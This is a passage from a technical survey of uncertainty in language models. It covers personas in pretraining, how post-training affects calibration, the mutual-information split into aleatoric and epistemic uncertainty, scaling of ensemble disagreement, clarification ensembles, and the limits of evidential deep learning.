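The mixture model implies that a good predictor should infer the kind of author from the text so far. Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, without author labels. Of the documents the network generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third. Halfway through a document, a linear classifier on the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first kind, 89% of the output was in that kind of author's style. The network's documents therefore contradicted one another, but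 its internal state tracked a single kind of author within each document.

In real text, the features of an author that carry over between documents make up what researchers call a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, asked whether models also group authors by how truthful they are. They used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. From the model's activations on the question alone, before it had written any answer, a linear classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. (F1 combines how many of the flagged cases are right with how many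 of the real cases get flagged.)

They then fine-tuned the model on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the improvement. The training questions contained no facts needed to answer the test questions, so fine-tuning more likely changed which kind of author the model imitates.

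Joshi and colleagues also trained a small network on arithmetic in which each operator had a true and a false meaning and different authors preferred different ones. Whoever the author was, classifiers could recover the true answer from the network's internal state 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, far above the scores for unrelated answers. The network apparently computed both answers and then chose one according to the author. The data named the author of each equation, which real text rarely does, so the experiment shows only that this can happen. If large models do the same, a model that has the fact may still give the true answer a low probability because the prompt looks like the work of someone who would get it wrong.

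### What post-training changes

All of this applies to base models, whose training pushes p towards p*. Post-training with preferences or rewards has a different goal, commonly to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. The optimal solution multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that in the disputed case raters give "1812" a reward of 1 and "1813" a reward of 0, and that β is 0.25. The odds on "1812" rise from 59:41 to about 79:1, and its probability rises from 59% to 99%, although the split among the authors hasn't changed and the raters may not have checked the date.

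Post-training also changes the weights on the authors in the mixture. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that post-training builds an assistant persona out of fragments of many speakers. As *R²A* (2026) summarizes the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), pretraining enables a model to simulate many personas, and post-training and context together shape the one it expresses. Kang and colleagues argue that a post-trained model's persona therefore depends little on the prompt, whereas a base model adopts one that fits the prompt. If so, the spread of a post-trained model's answers no longer estimates the spread among human writers.

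The effect on calibration is easier to measure. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

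Their explanation starts from the training loss. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from the answers it rates most likely. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its cross-entropy. Pretraining should find such an adjustment if it is easy to learn, which requires that the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Training on rewards or preferences provides no such pressure. In one comparison that fits this account well, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on example answers, still with cross-entropy, was better calibrated than one given additional training on preferences.

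The same account predicts that a model will be poorly calibrated when it reasons before answering, since it often cannot predict which answer the reasoning will reach. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. It measures expected calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. This error is the average gap between a model's probabilities and how often the answers are right. The table gives it in percentage points.

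| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but added 13.1 points of calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. Part of the problem is that the models gave an answer a higher probability of being correct, by 16 points on average, when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues trace to information hidden from the model, but here the effect depends on whose turn in the conversation contains the answer.

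The way benchmarks are scored may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains.

Post-training does not seem to erase the base model's information about its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activation-space directions tracking confidence in base models still change the stated confidence of their post-trained versions. Developers can also reward calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward models with 7 and 30 billion parameters for correct answers and for calibrated confidence estimates before and after reasoning.

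Even a base model that perfectly matches how often authors give each answer can be miscalibrated about correctness. On questions where authors split 59/41, it gives the majority answer a probability of 59%. If the majority is right on 80% of those questions, the model is underconfident in the majority answer, and if the majority is right on 40%, the model is overconfident.

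## Does mutual information measure what a model does not know?

Mutual information between the answer and the author can be high even for a perfect model. Most research on epistemic uncertainty applies the same formula to predictors instead of authors, where a predictor is anything that turns an input into probabilities, such as a trained network. If several predictors fit the training data about equally well but disagree on a question, the data apparently do not determine the answer, and the mutual information measures how much the predictors disagree.

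### The decomposition

Let p_θ be the prediction of predictor θ, and let p̄ be the average prediction, with each predictor weighted by its plausibility. For any two distributions, cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. With p_θ in the role of the truth and p̄ as the prediction, this gives

−Σ p_θ(y) log p̄(y) = H(p_θ) + KL(p_θ‖p̄).

Now average both sides over θ. On the left, log p̄(y) is the same for every predictor, so averaging just turns p_θ into p̄ and leaves the entropy of p̄:

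H(p̄) = average H(p_θ) + average KL(p_θ‖p̄).

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of predictor. It is zero only if all the predictors agree. Researchers usually interpret H(p̄) as the total uncertainty, the average entropy as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part.

The table applies the formula to coins. In each row, the listed biases are equally plausible and the averaged probability of heads is 1/2. Values are in nats, as in the rest of this section.

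| Possible biases | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

If the bias is known to be 0.5, there is nothing left to learn about the coin. If it could be either 0 or 1, learning which would settle the next toss. If it could be either 0.1 or 0.9, learning which would remove about half of the uncertainty about the toss.

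All four rows have the same averaged prediction, so the term depends on information that p̄ does not contain. A single checkpoint (one saved model) gives only one p_θ, so p̄ equals p_θ and the term is zero however little the model knows. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to an agent with a single predictive distribution for this reason. The term stays zero if we draw more answers from the checkpoint, because they all come from the same p_θ.

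Measuring mutual information therefore requires choosing a distribution over predictors. In Bayesian statistics this is the posterior, which weights each setting of the network's parameters by its prior probability and how well it explains the data. Nobody can compute the posterior for a large network. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the usual estimate, which samples K predictors and replaces each average over the posterior with an average over the sample. For separately trained networks, K is usually between five and ten because of the compute required. The estimated mutual information cannot exceed log K, so with two networks it is at most 0.69 nats.

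### Ignorance or disagreement?

The last two rows of the table are the basis of a well-known criticism. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that it should be highest when every bias is equally plausible, since that is the usual way to represent knowing nothing about a coin. The mutual-information term is only 0.19 nats in that case, and it reaches its maximum when the bias is known to be either 0 or 1, even though someone who has narrowed the bias down to two values knows something about the coin. They conclude that the term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

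The reply is that mutual information measures only how much learning the right predictor, p*, would help predict the next answer. If a coin could have any bias, someone told its exact bias would usually still be unsure of the next toss. Questions of fact are more like a coin whose bias is either 0 or 1. Someone who does not know whether an official was born in 1812 or 1813 still knows that the documents agree, so p* puts all its probability on one of the two years. Mutual information is then at its maximum, as it should be.

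Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without widening. Two predictors that give heads 40% and 60% have a mutual information of 0.02 nats, while two that give it 0% and 20% have 0.07. The values differ because mutual information is based on logarithmic loss, under which the gap between "impossible" and "one in five" matters more than an equal gap between two middling probabilities. Whether that is a defect depends on the decision being made.

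A more serious difficulty is that the average entropy, the other half of the decomposition, is only the learner's estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and this estimate depends on what the learner does not know. Suppose that every bias seems equally plausible but the coin is in fact fair. The decomposition attributes 0.19 of the 0.69 nats of entropy to ignorance, but the entropy would still be 0.69 nats after unlimited tosses. If the coin instead has two heads, the entropy would fall to zero. The reduction is 0.19 nats only on average over the coins that the learner considers possible.

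Wimmer and colleagues found signs of this when they trained image classifiers on growing shares of the same data. In three out of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew, even though the ambiguity of the images stayed the same. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates across twelve estimation methods. Inputs therefore rank in nearly the same order on both estimates, so having both adds little.

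Smith treats the mutual-information term as an estimator of how far the model's entropy would fall with unlimited data. The estimate can be poor even for simple models that update exactly by Bayes' rule, because it relies on the model to simulate the data it has not yet seen. Yet the term is better than entropy for choosing which examples to label next, even in set-ups where entropy is the better estimator of the fall with unlimited data. Smith explains that the term tracks how much the next label will reveal about the weights, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time. That the term chooses data well is therefore only weak evidence that it measures a model's total epistemic uncertainty.

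### Should there be two kinds at all?

Some critics reject the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An ICLR Blogposts essay lists nine schools of thought about what the two terms mean, some of which contradict each other. For the coin with a bias of either 0 or 1, epistemic uncertainty is maximal if it means disagreement among the plausible predictors, but close to zero if it means how many predictors remain plausible. The distinction is even less clear for chatbots because they can ask questions. A chatbot's uncertainty about what the user wants may be irreducible given the conversation so far, but one more question could remove it. The essay recommends choosing whichever estimator works best for the task, such as deciding when to abstain.

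Smith instead starts with a decision and a loss function, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. This is entropy when the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, and variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty is expected to fall as new data arrive, so it depends on the loss, the learning method and where the data come from.

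These arguments are reasons to define "epistemic" before using it. Reducible loss still has a definite value for any p and p*, and the mutual-information term still has one for any set of predictors. The open question is how closely the mutual-information term tracks reducible loss.

### What disagreement proves

Networks that disagree completely can still average to the true distribution, as the spelling example showed. Tomov and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of disagreement. However high the mutual-information term is, the averaged prediction may equal p*, and its reducible loss is then zero.

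Mutual information works when every question has a single right answer because it can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. A high value therefore means that the average is spread out, which guarantees a high reducible loss in this setting. If the networks are accurate, their individual predictions have little entropy, so mutual information nearly equals the entropy of the average. But then that entropy alone would do almost as well, without comparing the separate predictions.

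Still, even if the average is right, networks that disagree cannot all be right. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use an identity that makes this exact. Instead of averaging the probabilities of S networks, multiply them, take the S-th root, and divide by the sum Z of the results so that they add up to 1. Call this combined prediction the pool. For any true distribution p*,

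average reducible loss of the networks = −log Z + reducible loss of the pool.

The identity holds because the logarithm of the pool's prediction is the average of the logarithms of the networks' predictions minus log Z, and log Z is the same for every answer. Suppose network A gives 1812 a probability of 0.9 and 1813 a probability of 0.1, and network B gives the reverse. The square root of 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.3 for both years, so Z is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, the pool gives each year a probability of 0.5, and −log Z is 0.51.

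| True distribution | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average of A and B | Loss of the pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90/10 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Always 1812 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Although the losses depend on p*, the difference between them does not, so a user who knows nothing about p* can still be sure that the two networks have an average reducible loss of at least 0.51 nats on this question. A user with only a single prediction p can't rule out a reducible loss of zero, because p* might equal p.

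The guarantee covers the average network, not the pool, so a user who relies on the pool's answer learns nothing about that answer's error. The guarantee is also only a lower bound, which is zero when the networks agree, even if they all make the same mistake.

The mutual-information term is 0.37 nats in this example and differs from −log Z. The two are nearly equal when the networks' predictions are close together, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found similar trends for both. They prefer −log Z because it is exactly the loss that pooling removes, whereas the mutual-information term is the amount by which averaging the probabilities raises the entropy. The rest of the averaged prediction's entropy is the average entropy of the networks, which is usually interpreted as aleatoric but also contains any ignorance they share.

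### Which data would reduce it?

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove and then measure it with mutual information. Young proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. In the hidden-bit case, the answer equals a bit that the usual training data never reveal. The mutual information between the answer and the bit stays at log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the average entropy stays at zero. The measure therefore counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, but none of it fits the definition because more training data would not reduce it.

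The natural reply is that "reducible" means reducible by *some* data, and one label of the right kind would reveal the bit. Young accepts that this restores consistency, but reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. He therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty from two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, one that more of the same data would remove and one that only a different source would. If the official's birth year appears only in an undigitised parish register, the model's uncertainty about it is of the second kind, and more web text will not reduce it. Young also argues that the loose definition matters in practice even if no one defends it, because many systems respond to a high epistemic estimate by collecting more data from the usual source.

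Data can even raise the term. Suppose that a hidden bit and the answer are independent coin flips. Knowing the bit does not help predict the answer, so the term is zero. A sensor then reports whether the two match. Given the report, the bit determines the answer, so the term rises to 0.69 nats, although the answer is no more uncertain than before. Young found a smaller rise, from 0.0115 to 0.0145, as the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32 in a regression problem where the training data could not distinguish two hypotheses.

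In these cases the measure arguably gives the right result and the textbook definition is wrong. Young's other theorems are a bigger problem in practice because they concern ensembles, which people usually use to estimate the term.

In a noisier version, the answer matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true value of the term is 0.37 nats, as for the coin with a bias of 0.1 or 0.9. Half the members of an ideal ensemble would predict 90/10 and the other half 10/90. Young instead trained eight small networks on many instances of the problem, with both values of the bit. Always predicting 50/50 gives the lowest achievable loss, so all eight learned to do that. As their predictions converged, their mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, but the true value stayed at 0.37 nats.

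Disagreement can also overstate epistemic uncertainty. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent adjusts only what the data constrain and leaves the rest at its random starting value. Young shows that the variance of the ensemble's predictions is proportional to α², where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, even though the training data are the same. Ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

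Real ensembles fall between these two extremes. If the starting weights come from the prior and the training procedure keeps them anchored to it, the ensemble samples from the posterior, but few people train that way. The identity for −log Z still holds, because it applies to any set of predictions, and disagreement caused by random starting weights is still error in the individual networks. But Young's results rule out reading an ensemble's disagreement as the amount of information missing from the data.

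### How much error do language models share?

An ensemble's disagreement is useful for language models only if it accounts for much of their reducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call −log Z, averaged over many passages, the visible part of that loss. The pool's own reducible loss is the invisible part, because it consists of errors that the members share. Some of these errors arise because the members all have the same architecture and size, and no network of that size can represent p*.

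They measured both parts on web text collected in August 2026, which most of the models cannot have seen in training. They made 72 comparisons between public models and added 35 settings of their own character-level models, with up to 170 million parameters. The members of most ensembles differ only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. The Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations.

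As the number of parameters N grows, both parts shrink roughly as a power law. The table lists the fitted exponents, and a larger exponent means a faster decrease.

| Model family | What differs between members | Exponent of disagreement | Exponent of shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Seed | 0.138 or 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | Seed | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | Seed | 0.152 | 0.256 |
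| Delphi | Seed | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Qwen | Generation (2.5 or 3) | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Character-level models | Seed | 0.082 | 0.170 |

With the exponents for DataDecide on C4, making the models ten times larger lowers disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. Disagreement, the part of the reducible loss that an ensemble can detect, therefore becomes a larger share of that loss. If its share were 20% at one size, it would be 23% for models ten times larger and 26% for models a hundred times larger. Ensembles would then still miss most of the reducible loss even after large increases in model size.

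The main weakness is the estimate of shared error, which is the pool's loss minus the entropy of the text. Nobody knows that entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues take it to be 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334, and at some values in this range the visible share barely rises. The fits also cannot show whether the shared error or the total reducible loss follows a power law. If the total does, the visible share would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible, so the pattern would have to break down at some size. The exponents for disagreement do not depend on the entropy estimate.

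As a check, they replaced p* with the predictions of a large reference model in each family. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families, although its level depended on the reference. Among the larger public models, disagreement also ranked passages by estimated reducible loss better than a single model's entropy did. This result is more relevant to a user than the averages because it concerns which predictions to distrust. However, the reference model has its own gaps and may share some of them with the ensemble.

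Disagreement changed little with more training data once the character-level models had seen about 25 bytes per parameter. It also depended only weakly on context beyond about the first 16 tokens. As models grew, disagreement fell more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens, which may explain why the overall exponents are so small.

Pooling lowers the loss by exactly the visible part, so an ensemble beats one larger model with the same total compute whenever the visible part exceeds the gain from the larger size. On ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally narrowed with scale. On specialised material such as music notation and chess games, disagreement was sometimes several times higher, and some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model.

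### Cheaper ensembles

Training a large language model several times is too expensive for most developers. A cheaper method is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and finish training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character-level models. They branched after a fraction f of training and compared the disagreement with that of fully independent runs. The share lost was approximately

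0.857 × f^0.445.

Sharing the first 1% of training removes about 11% of the disagreement. Sharing the first half removes 63%, and sharing the first 90% removes an estimated 82%.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) ensembles need even less compute. They freeze the weights of one finished model and train several small sets of additional weights as the ensemble's members. With LoRA adapters attached to a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training, disagreement was two to four times lower than for full copies branched at the same point. According to the formula, those copies retain only about 30% of the independent disagreement, so the LoRA pairs retain roughly 8% to 15%. Giving the adapters far more capacity did not close the gap.

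Agreement within a LoRA ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the base model knows the answer. If the base model never learned the official's birth year, every member lacks that information too. The same concern applies to methods that build a distribution over weights from the end of a single training run. LoRA ensembles can still express uncertainty about the new task the adapters were trained on, and other researchers have reported good diversity for them in classification. But those researchers compared them with other ways of fine-tuning a shared model, not with independently pretrained models.

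Forcing the ensemble members to disagree does not work either. Adding a penalty for agreement increased disagreement at every model size, but it made each member worse by nearly as much as pooling their predictions helped. The ensemble then detected more error mainly because the penalty had added error.

### Varying the prompt instead of the model

Users of commercial models usually cannot retrain them, but they can change the prompt. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tried replacing the ensemble with one model given several different sets of worked examples. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. If the decomposition worked, the average entropy should have been higher for the ambiguous questions, but it averaged 0.13 for both groups.

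They then varied the question. A second model writes several clarifications C of it, and the first model answers each clarified version. The decomposition has the same form as before:

entropy of the averaged answer = average entropy given C + mutual information between answer and C.

Hou and colleagues reverse the usual interpretation. They read the mutual information as aleatoric, because answers that differ between clarifications show that the question has several meanings. They read the average entropy as epistemic, because a model that is still uncertain once the question is clear presumably lacks the answer. This assumes that ambiguity in the question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

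*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to teams or players. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to one version and "Yogi Berra" to the other, and the two versions are weighted equally, the average entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. All of that mutual information comes from uncertainty about which question the user meant, since the model answers both versions correctly.

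Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, by contrast, call this mutual information *epistemic*, because asking the user a question could remove it. The arithmetic and the practical advice are the same in both cases, which supports the critics' point that the label depends on what one can ask.

Walha and colleagues refine the method for answers that are similar but not identical. Ordinary entropy requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether two answers mean the same thing. They instead put the similarity of every pair of answers into a matrix, divide it by the number of answers, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues, called the von Neumann entropy. For two answers with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers have nothing in common (k = 0), 0.33 if k is 0.8, and 0 if they are identical (k = 1). The decomposition still works because it requires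 only that mixing distributions never lowers the entropy below the average entropy of the parts, which is true of von Neumann entropy.

They had GPT-4o write up to ten clarifications of each question and sampled ten answers to each clarification. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing ambiguous inputs from clear ones. AmbigInst is a synthetic set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities.

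| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, no clarifications | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarifications, ordinary entropy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Clarifications, von Neumann entropy | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Clarifications help, but performance on real questions is modest, and the main constraint seems to be the quality of the clarifications. In Hou and colleagues' own test on AmbigQA, the AUC was 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.90 with the dataset's reference clarifications. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) notes that the decomposition measures how much responses vary under a particular clarification procedure, not how ambiguous the question is.

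These experiments test the aleatoric part and the total, but not whether the average entropy alone measures missing knowledge. In some cases it clearly does not. For example, "Name one princess in *Frozen*" needs no clarification, so a model that correctly splits its answers between Elsa and Anna has about 0.63 nats of average entropy and no mutual information. The method would count all of this entropy as epistemic, although the model's reducible loss is zero. Conversely, a model that confidently gives the wrong birth year under every rewording has zero average entropy, so the method would assign it no epistemic uncertainty.

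## Can a model report its ignorance as a distribution over distributions or as a set?

Ensembles and clarified questions both measure uncertainty by comparing predictions from several runs. A single network could instead be trained to output the whole spread of predictions in one run. Its output could be a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions and gives the plausibility of each candidate for p*, or a credal set, which is the set of distributions that remain possible, usually closed and convex. Either format can distinguish the spelling question from the birth-year question, even though a single prediction would be 50/50 for both. It is difficult to train a network to produce the correct second-order distribution or credal set.

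### A distribution over probabilities

For a question with two answers, the usual second-order distribution is a Beta distribution over θ, the true probability of the first answer. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b), so a and b act like counts of past answers. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of θ is equally plausible. Beta(100, 100) puts about 95% of its probability between 0.43 and 0.57.

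Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both have a mean of 0.5, so both predict 50/50. The mutual information between the answer and θ is 0.19 nats for the first and 0.0025 nats for the second. With more than two answers, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one parameter per answer, and researchers often use their sum as an inverse measure of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output these parameters. The architecture barely changes, but the loss is a problem because the training data contain answers, not values of θ. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) compares 16 methods. Six average the prediction over θ and then compute its loss. The other ten compute the loss for each θ and then average the losses. The table shows the loss, in nats, that each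 approach assigns to three outputs. These values are the same whichever of the two answers is correct.

| Output | Loss of the averaged prediction | Loss averaged over the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.693 | 0.696 |
| All probability on θ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The loss of the averaged prediction depends only on the mean of the distribution over θ, so it is the same for narrow and wide distributions with the same mean. The averaged loss is lowest for the narrowest distribution, because logarithmic loss is convex and spreading θ around a fixed mean can only raise the average. A network would therefore get a lower loss by reporting certainty about θ, whether it was trained on one example or a million.

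### What the theorems rule out

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for a learner trained on repeated tosses of one coin, which outputs a distribution over the probability of heads, θ. Its reported uncertainty should fall, on average, as the tosses accumulate. With unlimited tosses, its distribution should shrink to a single point at the true θ. They prove that a learner trained only to minimize a convex loss averaged over its distribution fails to meet these requirements. The average loss is always lowest when the distribution is a single point, however few the tosses. After three heads and one tail, for example, the learner puts all its probability on θ = 0.75.

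They explain that the averaged loss is the expected loss of a learner that draws θ at random from its own distribution and predicts with that value. Predicting with the mean of that distribution every time would give a lower loss.

This leaves open whether some cleverer loss would work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) therefore consider any loss that compares a second-order report with one observed answer. They call the resulting scoring rule proper if an honest report of one's beliefs is always among the best reports, and strictly proper if it is the only best one. For classification, they state that no loss gives a proper rule under either of two conditions:

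- The loss is almost continuous, and for each answer it ranks reports exactly by the mean probability they give that answer.
- For some answer, one report has a lower loss than another despite giving that answer a lower mean probability, and the gaps between its losses on different answers add up to no more than the other report's.

They note that the two conditions do not cover every possible loss. The first condition also seems too broad as stated. The squared error of the averaged prediction meets it, yet that loss is proper, because honest reports always minimise it. It is not *strictly* proper, because every report with the right mean does equally well.

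A short argument against strict propriety needs neither condition. A learner whose belief about θ is Beta(1, 1) and one whose belief is Beta(100, 100) both give each answer probability one half. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for both learners, so a report that is uniquely best for one is also uniquely best for the other. As in the X-ray problem, single answers look the same whether every case is ambiguous or the cases differ. The argument fails if the loss scores two answers to the same question together, because the probability that they agree depends on the spread of θ as well as its mean.

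### The penalty sets the width

To prevent the collapse to a point, most evidential methods penalise narrow distributions. A common choice adds λ times the KL divergence from the output to the flat distribution, for every training example. With logarithmic loss, we can work out the best output exactly. If a fraction f of the tosses are heads, it is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ).

The number of tosses does not appear in this formula. The table compares the standard deviation of θ under this output with that under the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior, when half the tosses are heads.

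| Tosses | Bayesian posterior | Penalty with λ = 1 | Penalty with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With λ = 1, the output is too wide after ten tosses and is still too wide after a million. With λ = 0.01, it is too narrow at first and too wide later.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. It shows that three objectives with different justifications are equivalent, and that all three push the output towards a target that does not depend on the sample size. With a flat prior and K possible answers, the parameters of that target add up to K + 1/λ for every input. A perfectly trained network would therefore report the same amount of evidence for a question that appeared once in training as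 for one that appeared a million times.

Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that a large enough λ stops the distribution from shrinking to a point, while a small enough λ makes it a point from the start. They left open whether some value in between could avoid both problems. For logarithmic loss with a flat prior, the formula above shows that no positive λ does.

In their simulation, which used squared error, the spread shrank as data accumulated, unlike in the formula. The results depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses, which suggests that the penalty counted once for the whole dataset instead of once per toss. The width still depended on λ even after 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, when the entropy of the output was 1.6 bits with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 bits with λ = 10, on a scale from 0 for a point to about 10 for the flat distribution. The values were nearly the same for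 a coin that came up heads 5% of the time.

Minimising the total gives exactly the Bayesian posterior if the loss is logarithmic, λ is 1 and the penalty counts once. This fits Bengs and colleagues' conclusion that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian and requires a prior. The prior influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

### Why evidential methods still pass some tests

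Evidential networks often do well at flagging inputs unlike the training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly, and that they are better understood as detectors of unusual inputs. Some are also trained on a separate collection of outliers, with the flat distribution as the target, so they learn to recognise what their designers chose as unusual.

That helps little with the minor official, because a question about an obscure person's birth year looks much like one about a famous person's. The question may not be unusual even when the model lacks the answer.

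Jürgens and colleagues point out that flagging unusual inputs only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, so a method that does this well may still report the wrong amounts of uncertainty. They judge the amounts against a reference distribution, defined as the spread of predictions that would result from retraining an ordinary network on fresh training sets of the same size. They show, both theoretically and experimentally, that evidential methods do not reproduce this distribution.

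Shen and colleagues suggest a similar remedy. They train networks on resampled versions of the data, then train a single evidential network to imitate the resulting spread. This improved performance on the usual tests but lost part of the saving in computation. The width now reflects something about the data because it is learned from the spread across several training runs, but it has the same limits as any ensemble.

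### Epistemic calibration

Another approach is to take the second-order distribution as given and check it against outcomes. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a yes-or-no predictor epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the rate of "yes" outcomes equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration of the mean, in which errors on inputs with wide distributions could cancel out errors on inputs with narrow ones.

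The definition can also be written in terms of variance. Let r be the rate of "yes" among inputs that receive a given distribution, and let m be the distribution's mean. If we draw θ from the distribution, its expected squared distance from r is

(r − m)² + variance.

This equals the variance exactly when r = m. Hoarau therefore describes a model as epistemically calibrated when its reported variance matches the squared error of the predictions drawn from it.

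His impossibility theorem follows from the definition. If a predictor is epistemically calibrated, the rate of "yes" depends only on the mean of its prediction, so the spread adds no information about the answer once we know the mean. For example, when the mean is 50%, the answer must be "yes" half of the time, whether the spread is wide or narrow.

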